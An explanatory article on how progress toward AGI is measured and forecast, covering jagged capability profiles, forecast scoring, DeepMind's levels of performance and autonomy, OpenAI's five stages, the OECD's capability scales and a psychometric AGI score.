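# Graded measures of progress toward AGI, and the forecasts built on them

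## Why one arrival date for AGI is hard to define

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Authors set the bar in different places. Some require the performance of a typical adult, others require that of the best professionals, and others count only work with economic value. Forecasters usually predict a year or a range of years for AGI's arrival, which treats AGI as a single event. Some researchers have proposed forecasting along a scale instead, such as the length of the tasks AI systems will be able to complete in a given year, or their scores on a list of abilities. The first reason to do so is that AI systems are much better at some tasks than at others.

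### Jagged capabilities

A capability profile lists a system's scores for each ability or task without combining them into one number. A profile is jagged when it has large gaps, relative to people, between its strong and weak areas. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner traces the word to a study co-authored by the management researcher Ethan Mollick and credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with popularizing it.

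Two events from November 2026 show how wide the gaps are. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof, developed with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers. Four days later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of 544 elementary prompts. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them.

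The five best models got 96% to 98% of these prompts right on a single try. But Kelly and colleagues had grouped the prompts into families of four close variants, and when a model had to answer every variant correctly on every try, the same five models succeeded on only 80.5% to 92.4% of families. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved visual perception. These results overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed prompts on which at least one of five calibration models had already made a mistake. But the models still failed at tasks, such as counting mugs, that few people who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis would find hard.

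Whether an ability counts as strong or weak depends on the comparison group. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the human average from a model's score on a task and divides by the human standard deviation. The result, a z-score, is the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. The paper caps z-scores, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill does not outweigh the rest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which gives a z-score of 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives −1.02. The paper's jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z-scores, which is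 1.50 for these two and would be zero for a model that beat people by the same margin at everything.

The index fell to 0.91 for the newer Gemini 3 Pro, but two tasks are too few to show that the model is smoother, and Morris and colleagues intend the numbers only as an illustration. A falling index may also just mean that the tests no longer have hard enough questions. The competition has 15 questions, so no model can get a z-score above 2.50 on it, and a perfect score on the puzzles is worth only 1.57. A model with full marks on both would have an index of about 0.47, whatever its abilities beyond those tests.

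### What a date forecast consists of

A date forecast has three parts. The first is a threshold, such as "AI outperforms people at every task". The second is a probability distribution over dates. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that the threshold is met by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2070, which leaves 20% for later or never. The median is the year when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, which is 2040 in this example, and it is often the only number reported. The third part is a set of criteria, written in advance, for deciding whether the threshold has been met. Forecasters call settling the question by these criteria "resolution".

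The choice of threshold can move the forecast date for AGI by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review the main forecasting methods for the research organization RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (language models drafted most of the prose, which the four authors then checked and revised). They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that outperform humans at every task) and 2116 for "full automation of labor". They attribute the later date partly to the need for economic deployment as well as capability. Wording probably accounts for some of the 69-year gap, since they also report that framing the same definition differently can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

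Nobody can tell whether AI has reached AGI just by observing it, so a forecasting platform has to substitute something concrete, such as a list of tests to pass. Sarma and colleagues point out that this narrows the definition and that narrower definitions are easier to meet, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

### One system, three arrival dates

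Suppose researchers test an AI system on four abilities each year and express each score as a percentile among skilled adults. A score of 90 means the system does better than 90% of those adults.

| | Mathematics | Writing | Vision | Learning on the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 90 | 80 | 40 | 1 |
| Year 5 | 99 | 92 | 90 | 25 |
| Year 10 | 99 | 97 | 95 | 50 |

Suppose also that three forecasters define AGI differently. Ana requires an average score of at least 50. Ben requires expert performance, a score of 90 or more, on at least three of the four abilities. Chloe requires at least 50 on every ability, because she thinks a general intelligence can't be seriously weak in any of them.

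In Year 1 the average is about 53, so AGI has arrived by Ana's definition but not by the other two. If the system first meets Ben's definition in Year 5 and Chloe's in Year 10, the arrival dates span nine years. All three people accept every number in the table but disagree about how to combine them, and further testing won't settle that disagreement.

Published definitions differ at least as much. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine of them and placed several on a scale that rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's definition, which already counted the chatbots of mid-2023 as AGI, matched the "Emerging" level. The definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", matched "Exceptional", three levels higher. OpenAI has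 since claimed that the AGI era has begun, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Whether that is true depends heavily on which level one means by AGI.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that everyone could agree on "human-level" as the threshold: people vary enormously, and there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities, and no fixed budget of time and tools for comparing a person with a machine.

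### The argument for graded scales

The argument starts from the claim that capabilities advance unevenly. The evidence for this is good, even within one line of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its coding agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs and serves models. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. Morris and colleagues (2026) expect the unevenness to last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked. Different systems may also share the same strengths and weaknesses. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability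 for workplace tasks* (2026) reports profiles of broadly similar shape, with language near the top and planning near the bottom. If the profiles are that similar, one overall number would rank those systems nearly as well as a full profile.

If capabilities advance unevenly, AI will meet different reasonable definitions of AGI at different times, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe. If progress is fast enough, though, AI might meet all of them within two or three years, and the choice of definition would hardly affect anyone's plans. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines even when they use the same definition.

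Another part of the argument is that the consequences people care about come from particular capabilities, not from the label "AGI". An AI system that excels at finding software vulnerabilities endangers banks and power grids whether or not it can count coffee mugs. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already tie their stricter safety measures to specific dangerous capabilities, which may appear before AGI, however it is defined.

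But many consequences need several abilities at once. Planning a biological attack takes both reasoning and domain knowledge, and a worker may keep a job while AI still can't do one essential part of it. For this reason, Morris and colleagues still use "AGI" to mean the floor of a system's abilities, the level it reaches in nearly every area. They expect a model with a very low floor to have little effect on society, even if it has some high peaks. This seems the most serious objection, because it means that a forecast of the floor contains information that a list of peaks leaves out.

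Advocates of graded scales conclude that a scale is more informative than a single date. In one sense this must be right, because a forecast of when AI will reach each of five points on a scale includes a date for every point, and the other four dates can't be worked out from any one of them. But the extra dates are useful only if the points are clearly defined, and building a scale requires the same choices of tasks, weights and comparison groups that made AGI hard to define. Even the ladder of levels gets only partial credit on one criterion in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), because the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification.

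### Ranks, steps and ratios

Scales also differ in how much arithmetic they allow. The levels form an ordinal scale, on which only rank has meaning. "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" at the 90th and "Exceptional" at the 99th. The step from Competent to Expert is 40 percentile points, and the step from Expert to Exceptional is 9. If human skill follows a bell curve, the same steps are about 1.3 and 1.0 standard deviations. Neither pair of numbers is the true distance between the levels, because the scale doesn't define one.

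Averages are risky for the same reason. Ana's definition averaged percentiles, and the Year 1 system passed with 53. In standard deviations on a bell curve, its four scores are roughly 1.28, 0.84, −0.25 and −2.33, which average about −0.1. By that measure, the system is slightly below the average skilled adult and fails. The results differ because percentiles understate how extreme a 1st-percentile score is, so whether AGI has arrived depends on the choice of unit.

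On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps have equal meaning. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too. For example, a four-hour task takes a person twice as long as a two-hour task. A forecaster who measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete can therefore estimate how many months that length takes to double, and extend the trend. With levels, a forecaster cannot infer from a rise of one level in three years when the next will come. However, doubling the task length does not necessarily mean doubling ability. Doubling from one hour to two may be much easier or much harder than doubling from one month to two.

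### Scoring a forecast

Once a question resolves, forecasters can score the probabilities that people gave. The most common method is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

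Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident but wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because they get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that the best AI score on some test will reach 60 by the end of next year, a 60% chance that it will reach 70, and a 20% chance that it will reach 80. The best score turns out to be 74, so the first two events happened and the third did not. The three Brier scores are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. Their average is 0.07, far better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

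A forecast that gives only a date for AGI offers much less to score. A forecaster can turn it into yes-or-no questions ("by 2030?", "by 2035?"), but until someone declares the threshold met, every answer is "not yet", and an overcautious forecaster looks as good as a well-informed one. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Graded questions resolve sooner and in larger numbers, but counting them can overstate how much a forecaster has been tested. In the example, a single test result settled all three questions, so the forecaster passed something closer to one trial than three.

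## Levels that separate performance from generality

The ranks "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" come from Levels of AGI, a framework released in November 2023 by eight Google DeepMind researchers, including Meredith Ringel Morris and Shane Legg. They published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it can do at that level. A chess program can play superbly but do almost nothing else, while the chatbots of 2023 could attempt nearly any task but did much of the work badly.

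### Six principles

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from the nine definitions of AGI they had compared:

1. Judge what a system can do, whatever process it uses. Consciousness and humanlike thinking are therefore not requirements.
2. Measure both generality and performance. A chatbot that can write code but often gets it wrong is general without being good enough.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask for help. A robot body would add to a system's generality, but AGI doesn't need one.
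4. Count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. Otherwise a legal ban on AI doctors would make AI look worse at medicine.
5. Test systems on realistic tasks that people value, even if artificial tests are easier to score.
6. Describe the path to AGI and not only the endpoint.

The same system can get different ratings depending on whether raters count its potential or insist on realistic tests. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. But they added that it might be only Competent in practice, since most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures.

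### The matrix

The matrix has one column for narrow systems, which handle a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and another for general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones. Morris and colleagues placed the examples in the matrix in 2023 and described their placements as approximate.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
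|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people doing small tasks online) |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU (a rule-based program from 1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
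| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet (artificial superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" are any adults who have the relevant skill, so Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. The Emerging level is defined by comparison with unskilled people instead, and it covers a huge range. A system that drafts contracts slightly better than someone with no legal training is Emerging at that task, and so is a system that falls just short of the median lawyer. A forecaster who tracked only the level would miss all the progress between those two points.

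A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. The chatbots of 2023 were only "Emerging AGI" because they were Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other things. Morris and colleagues recommended that developers publish this mixture of levels in each model's documentation.

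The weakest part of the matrix is its treatment of generality. It has only two columns, so a system that could handle every kind of legal work might share one with a spam filter. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such criteria, explains that these levels depend on the number and diversity of tasks a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) proposes a smaller change, adding a "Broad" column between the other two for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks in several domains.

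### Autonomy, and the comparison with self-driving cars

Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale because it depends partly on how much people choose to give a system. A more capable system makes more autonomy possible, but a teacher may still want pupils to write essays without AI.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Capability that probably makes it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
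| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a person asks for it | Summarizing documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | A person and an AI system work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
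| 4: Expert | AI leads, and a person guides it or does sub-tasks | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works on its own | A fully autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Narrow systems generally need a higher level than general ones to support the same autonomy, because general systems perform unevenly across tasks. A general system rated Emerging overall may already be Competent or even Expert at the user's task.

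Developers have since given AI systems more independence than the last column suggests. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing research tasks that took them four to eight hours. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks of that length still needed a human to intervene at least once, and people set the research priorities. These agents fall short of level 5, which Morris and colleagues reserve for systems that can act safely without continuous oversight, but they do much more than answer questions on request.

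The sixth principle is modeled on the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also describes the two schemes as analogous. The analogy is fair in one respect, since regulators and carmakers can discuss a "Level 3" car without agreeing on what it means for a car to drive itself.

But the driving levels depend on how the driver and the car divide the work. At Level 2 the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as one city in good weather, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. No level requires the car to drive better than 50% or 90% of motorists, so a robotaxi that drives poorly can still be Level 4. The driving levels therefore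 resemble the autonomy scale much more than the performance scale.

Driving is also a single activity, so Morris and colleagues would put even a Level 5 car in the narrow column, as Exceptional or Superhuman. Engineers can list the roads, speeds and weather a car must handle, but there is no agreed list of the tasks that make up general intelligence.

### Placements since 2023

The September 2025 revision renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept the placements from two years earlier. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise report that systems from about 2024 reached only Emerging AGI on this framework.

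DeepMind's researchers have since written extensively about the subject without assigning a level to a current model. In January 2026 Morris and colleagues described the level as a floor and left open which level today's floor is at. Two months later Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed testing AI on ten cognitive faculties, such as attention, memory and reasoning, but they illustrated the method only with hypothetical systems. Legg also co-authored that paper. On the DeepMind Institute's website, he and two colleagues write "As we near AGI", which suggests that he thinks AI has not yet reached it. The 2023 paper matched Legg's own definition of AGI to the Competent level, so he presumably places current systems below that. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, already treats progress from AGI to superintelligence as a subject for empirical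 research.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

### Assigning a level to Gemini 3 Pro

Morris and colleagues illustrated their jaggedness index with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model at the start of 2026. It scored 14.25 out of 15 on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which is 2.29 standard deviations above the human average. On the visual puzzles it scored 75%, which is 0.47 standard deviations above the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, these results are at about the 99th and 68th percentiles.

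By the matrix, Gemini 3 Pro is Expert at mathematics and Competent at the puzzles. A mathematics score of 14.38, about an eighth of a question higher, would have made it Exceptional in that subject. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was at about the 15th percentile on the puzzles, which made it Emerging. If these two tests covered all of general intelligence, Gemini 3 Pro would be a Competent AGI. A real rating depends at least as much on the framework's wording as on the scores.

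One difficulty is the phrase "skilled adults". The people who sit this examination are high-school students who qualified through an earlier contest, so they are highly skilled but mostly not adults. For the puzzles, Morris and colleagues used the average of ordinary people, skilled or not. The choice of comparison group can move a rating by two levels. Suppose only 2% of adults can do contest mathematics at all. A system that beats a tenth of those people is Emerging under the 2023 wording, but it beats about 98.2% of all adults, so it would be Expert if all adults were the comparison group. Burnell and colleagues have moved toward a broader group, a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary education.

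"Most tasks" is just as vague. In one passage, Morris and colleagues let a system qualify by passing "the majority" of some future benchmark, but in another they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%. A model might reach the 90th percentile on 12 of 20 tasks, fall between the 50th and 90th on five, and beat only unskilled people on the other three. It would be Expert if "most" means more than half, Competent if it means at least 80%, and Emerging if it means at least 90%.

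Physical tasks would change the result even more. If three of the 20 tasks were cooking, plumbing and nursing, a language model without a body would fail all three, and under a 90% rule it wouldn't even be Emerging. The 2023 framework avoids this by not requiring physical tasks. However, Burnell and colleagues list motor control as a cognitive ability, under the faculty of producing outputs, so DeepMind's position on physical tasks is less settled than the third principle implies.

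The description of the general column also mentions learning new skills. Morris and colleagues leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory at certain levels. If learning is compulsory, it could keep a model that is excellent at everything else from reaching a higher level. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the material they are given, and they want AI to retain new skills over time.

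A system's score can depend on which software counts as part of the system. The AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The principle of counting potential supports using the higher score. Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, but they want the human participants to have the same tools.

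Gemini 3 Pro is probably still an Emerging AGI on the strict reading of "most", and it is Competent on a loose reading. The strict reading seems closer to what Morris and colleagues intended, since they expected "most" to be a very high share. The same doubt applies to newer models. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and those abilities could decide the rating.

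### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a scale that ranks AI systems by the role they can fill. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, the company's senior leaders devised it and considered it a work in progress. It has five stages:

1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
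3. Agents can spend several days taking actions for a user.
4. Innovators can come up with new innovations.
5. Organizations can do the work of an entire organization.

OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at the first stage and close to the second.

A scale of this kind implies that AI will take on the roles in order, but it may not have done so. Williams reported that a mathematician at Anthropic developed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude, which looks like the work of an Innovator. Yet OpenAI's agents often needed human help with research tasks of less than a day, so they probably could not have done such work unaided for several days. The comparison is loose because the two companies' systems differ, but AI capabilities are jagged, so some systems will probably reach stages out of order. The bar for an Innovator may also be lower than inventing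 something itself, since Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) describes an Innovator as AI that can "aid in invention".

The stages indicate what kind of work a person could hand over, which percentiles leave out. A system might answer single questions better than 90% of professionals and still be unable to manage a project for a week. But the stages don't measure quality, except by comparison with a doctorate. An agent that spent three days planning a holiday and did it badly would arguably still meet the description of stage 3. The scale also has no place for a narrow system such as AlphaFold, however valuable it is.

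### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025. It uses a separate five-level scale for each of nine domains and doesn't combine them. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them. Where no suitable tests existed, the experts used their own judgment.

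The ratings in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* describe the state of the art in November 2024, so they are now history:

| Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|
| Language | Social interaction |
| Creativity | Problem solving |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Metacognition and critical thinking |
| Vision | Manipulation of objects |
| | Robotic intelligence |

The OECD acknowledged that the ratings needed updating for the systems of 2025 and planned to do this in early 2026.

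The OECD put the steps that AI had already achieved at the bottom of each scale and the remaining ones at the top, and it says that this is indirectly why every rating came out as 2 or 3. A rating of 3 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability. The levels also don't line up across domains. For instance, AI stops inventing facts only at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but it learns to evaluate its knowledge critically at level 3 of the metacognition scale.

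The OECD also rates the field as a whole, whereas Morris and colleagues rate one system at a time. It rated creativity at level 3 because of systems like AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, although typical language models were at level 2. A profile of the best system in each domain overstates how much a single system can do, and a buyer can't use it to predict what any one product will do.

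An advantage of the nine ratings is that they can be matched to jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares them with the abilities each occupation requires. AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of administrative work and routine information processing, and is furthest from meeting those of jobs that involve contextual judgment, understanding other people and taking responsibility. Some occupations are more exposed to language systems and others to robots. A single rating such as "Emerging AGI" doesn't show these differences, because it would be the same for a bookkeeper's job and a roofer's.

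The OECD criticizes DeepMind's definition of superhuman AI, "outperforms 100% of humans", as abstract and hard to measure. It suggests level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Since two of the scales concern robots and handling objects, this benchmark would require physical skills, contrary to the third principle of Morris and colleagues. The OECD's own rule for assigning levels also allows exceptions, since a system must reliably have only "most aspects" of a level's description. Its experts considered language models borderline between levels 2 and 3 for language and settled on 3, even though the models still invented facts and couldn't learn dynamically.

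### Do levels multiply the threshold problem?

A skeptic could say that levels turn one unanswerable question into five, because people already disagree about where the single threshold for AGI lies and the general column of the matrix has five boundaries. Arguments about whether a model is AGI would become arguments about whether it is Competent or Expert AGI. Adding five levels of generality would create even more boundaries.

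The best defense of using several levels is that their boundaries share most of their difficulties. Once researchers agree on the tasks, the comparison group and the meaning of "most", they can set every boundary from Competent to Exceptional by changing only the percentile. The percentiles are conventions, like the pass mark of an exam, and people can use them without believing that anything special happens at the 90th. Levels may also lower the stakes of each dispute, since moving a system up one level is a smaller concession than announcing that AGI has arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives the framework partial credit for making it harder to move the goalposts by spreading the question over several levels. But the framework has no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing the tests, and those decisions remain tied to DeepMind, which builds some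 of the systems being graded.

This reply works only if somebody builds the test, and Morris and colleagues deliberately didn't propose one. They described a "living benchmark" that testers would keep adding tasks to. Testers could show that a system has not reached a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken literally, this standard is very demanding. A model that can help prove famous theorems might fall short because it fails on a few pictures of coffee mugs. Until such a benchmark exists, a forecast of "Competent AGI by 2030" will be nearly as hard to settle as a forecast of AGI.

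The extra boundaries would be easier to justify if each marked a change in AI's effects on the world. In 2023 Morris and colleagues expected widespread job displacement around Expert AGI and the most extreme risks at Exceptional AGI and above. By 2026 they thought a system might replace workers in some sectors before reaching Expert AGI, if its performance was at least Competent across tasks and higher on the right ones. This weakens the link between a level and its consequences.

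Cut-offs also discard information, as when an eighth of a question separated Expert from Exceptional. Burnell and colleagues would avoid this by reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms on each of the ten faculties, with an estimate of the uncertainty and no overall level.

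## Scoring AI on a profile of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues also score AI ability by ability, but they add up the scores. In October 2025 they proposed a scale from 0% to 100%, with AGI at 100%. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they took a list of human abilities from psychology and tested two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, on each one.

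### The theory behind the list

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. Much of the remaining variation is shared among similar tests. For example, someone who is unusually good at one memory test will probably be good at other memory tests.

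Psychologists find these patterns with factor analysis. They give many tests to many people, calculate how strongly each pair of tests is correlated, and look for a small number of underlying factors that would produce those correlations. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines about a century of such studies into a hierarchy. It has general intelligence at the top, then broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and then narrow ones, such as spotting the rule behind a pattern.

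Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this theory. It has critics, but psychologists developed it to explain people's scores, not to judge AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes that independent origin from Hendrycks and colleagues' later choices, including which tests to adapt and how to weight them.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

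Hendrycks and colleagues based ten abilities on the theory's broad ones and made each worth 10 percentage points. They left out physical skills.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognizing letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
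| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, working out what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 or 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
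| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 or 58 |

GPT-5 has two totals because the paper's summary gives it 5 points for working memory, but the detailed scores for that ability add up to 4. The lower total is probably correct.

These results are from 2025, and the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Newer models would probably score higher, but even a large advance in one ability can add very little to the total. Adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when it changes, is worth only one point out of 100, and GPT-5 got no credit for it. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing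 GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the better of the two models scored 0.43% on those games, and GPT-6 Astra later scored more than 60%.

### How a system earns points

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can test a model by hand, use the best tests available at the time, and publish their own estimate of its score. The paper gives sample questions for each task and often a pass mark on an existing test.

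For science, a system earns one point for each subject in which it gets a 5, the top grade, on an Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take. The maximum is two points, because the aim is to check for a fair knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject. For inductive reasoning, testers use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test taker works out what completes a pattern. A system earns no points below the human median, one point from the 50th percentile and two from the 90th. It takes the test twice, once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions.

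Four of the points are all or nothing. To earn them, a model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, without searching the internet. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of them. A successor that cut this rate to 6% would still earn none of the four points, but a further cut to 4% would earn them all. Forecasters who extend a trend in the total score should therefore expect jumps that don't correspond to sudden improvements.

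The pass marks are also based on different groups of people. Full marks on the matrices require beating 90% of people, but the speed tests require only the average performance of a well-educated adult. Full marks in mathematics require multivariate calculus. Hardly any well-educated adults would score 100%, so an AI system that matched a typical graduate at everything would fall short of AGI on this scale. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score represents someone who has mastered everything on the list.

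### The missing memory and its substitutes

To test long-term memory storage, the tester gives the system something new, such as a phone number, a 3,000-word story, or the names and hobbies of some invented people. The system then goes through the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences. Finally, the tester asks about the material in a new session, so the system can't look back at the earlier conversation.

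GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott explain that such models are "frozen" after training and start every session afresh. *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

Users may not notice the gap because a model can often compensate for it. A model's context window, the material it can take into account at once, can be long enough to hold all the code for a large program. This uses working memory as a substitute for storage, but it takes a lot of computing power and doesn't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, looking up facts online can hide how unreliable a model's own recall is. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that people who mistake them for real abilities may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

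A workaround for missing memory may deserve some credit. People keep diaries, and a model that saved notes and reliably used them a month later would have most of what a user wants from memory. Burnell and colleagues would judge memory only by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools from the storage tests, but they don't say whether a product's built-in notes are external. The answer could change a system's score by up to ten points. It would matter less for a system that can't carry lessons from one session to the next at all, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes GPT-6 Astra's self-learning as lasting for one session.

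Khoja, who also worked on the AGI score, thinks memory storage is the only one of the ten abilities that still needs a breakthrough, perhaps on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. He expects ordinary engineering to fix the rest. In October 2025 he gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When AI Frontiers reposted his essay with Hiscott, he added that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. The forecast depends largely on progress in memory, because a system with a zero on any ability can score at most 90%.

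### DeepMind's ten faculties

The cognitive framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 also has ten parts, but it divides the mind differently. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

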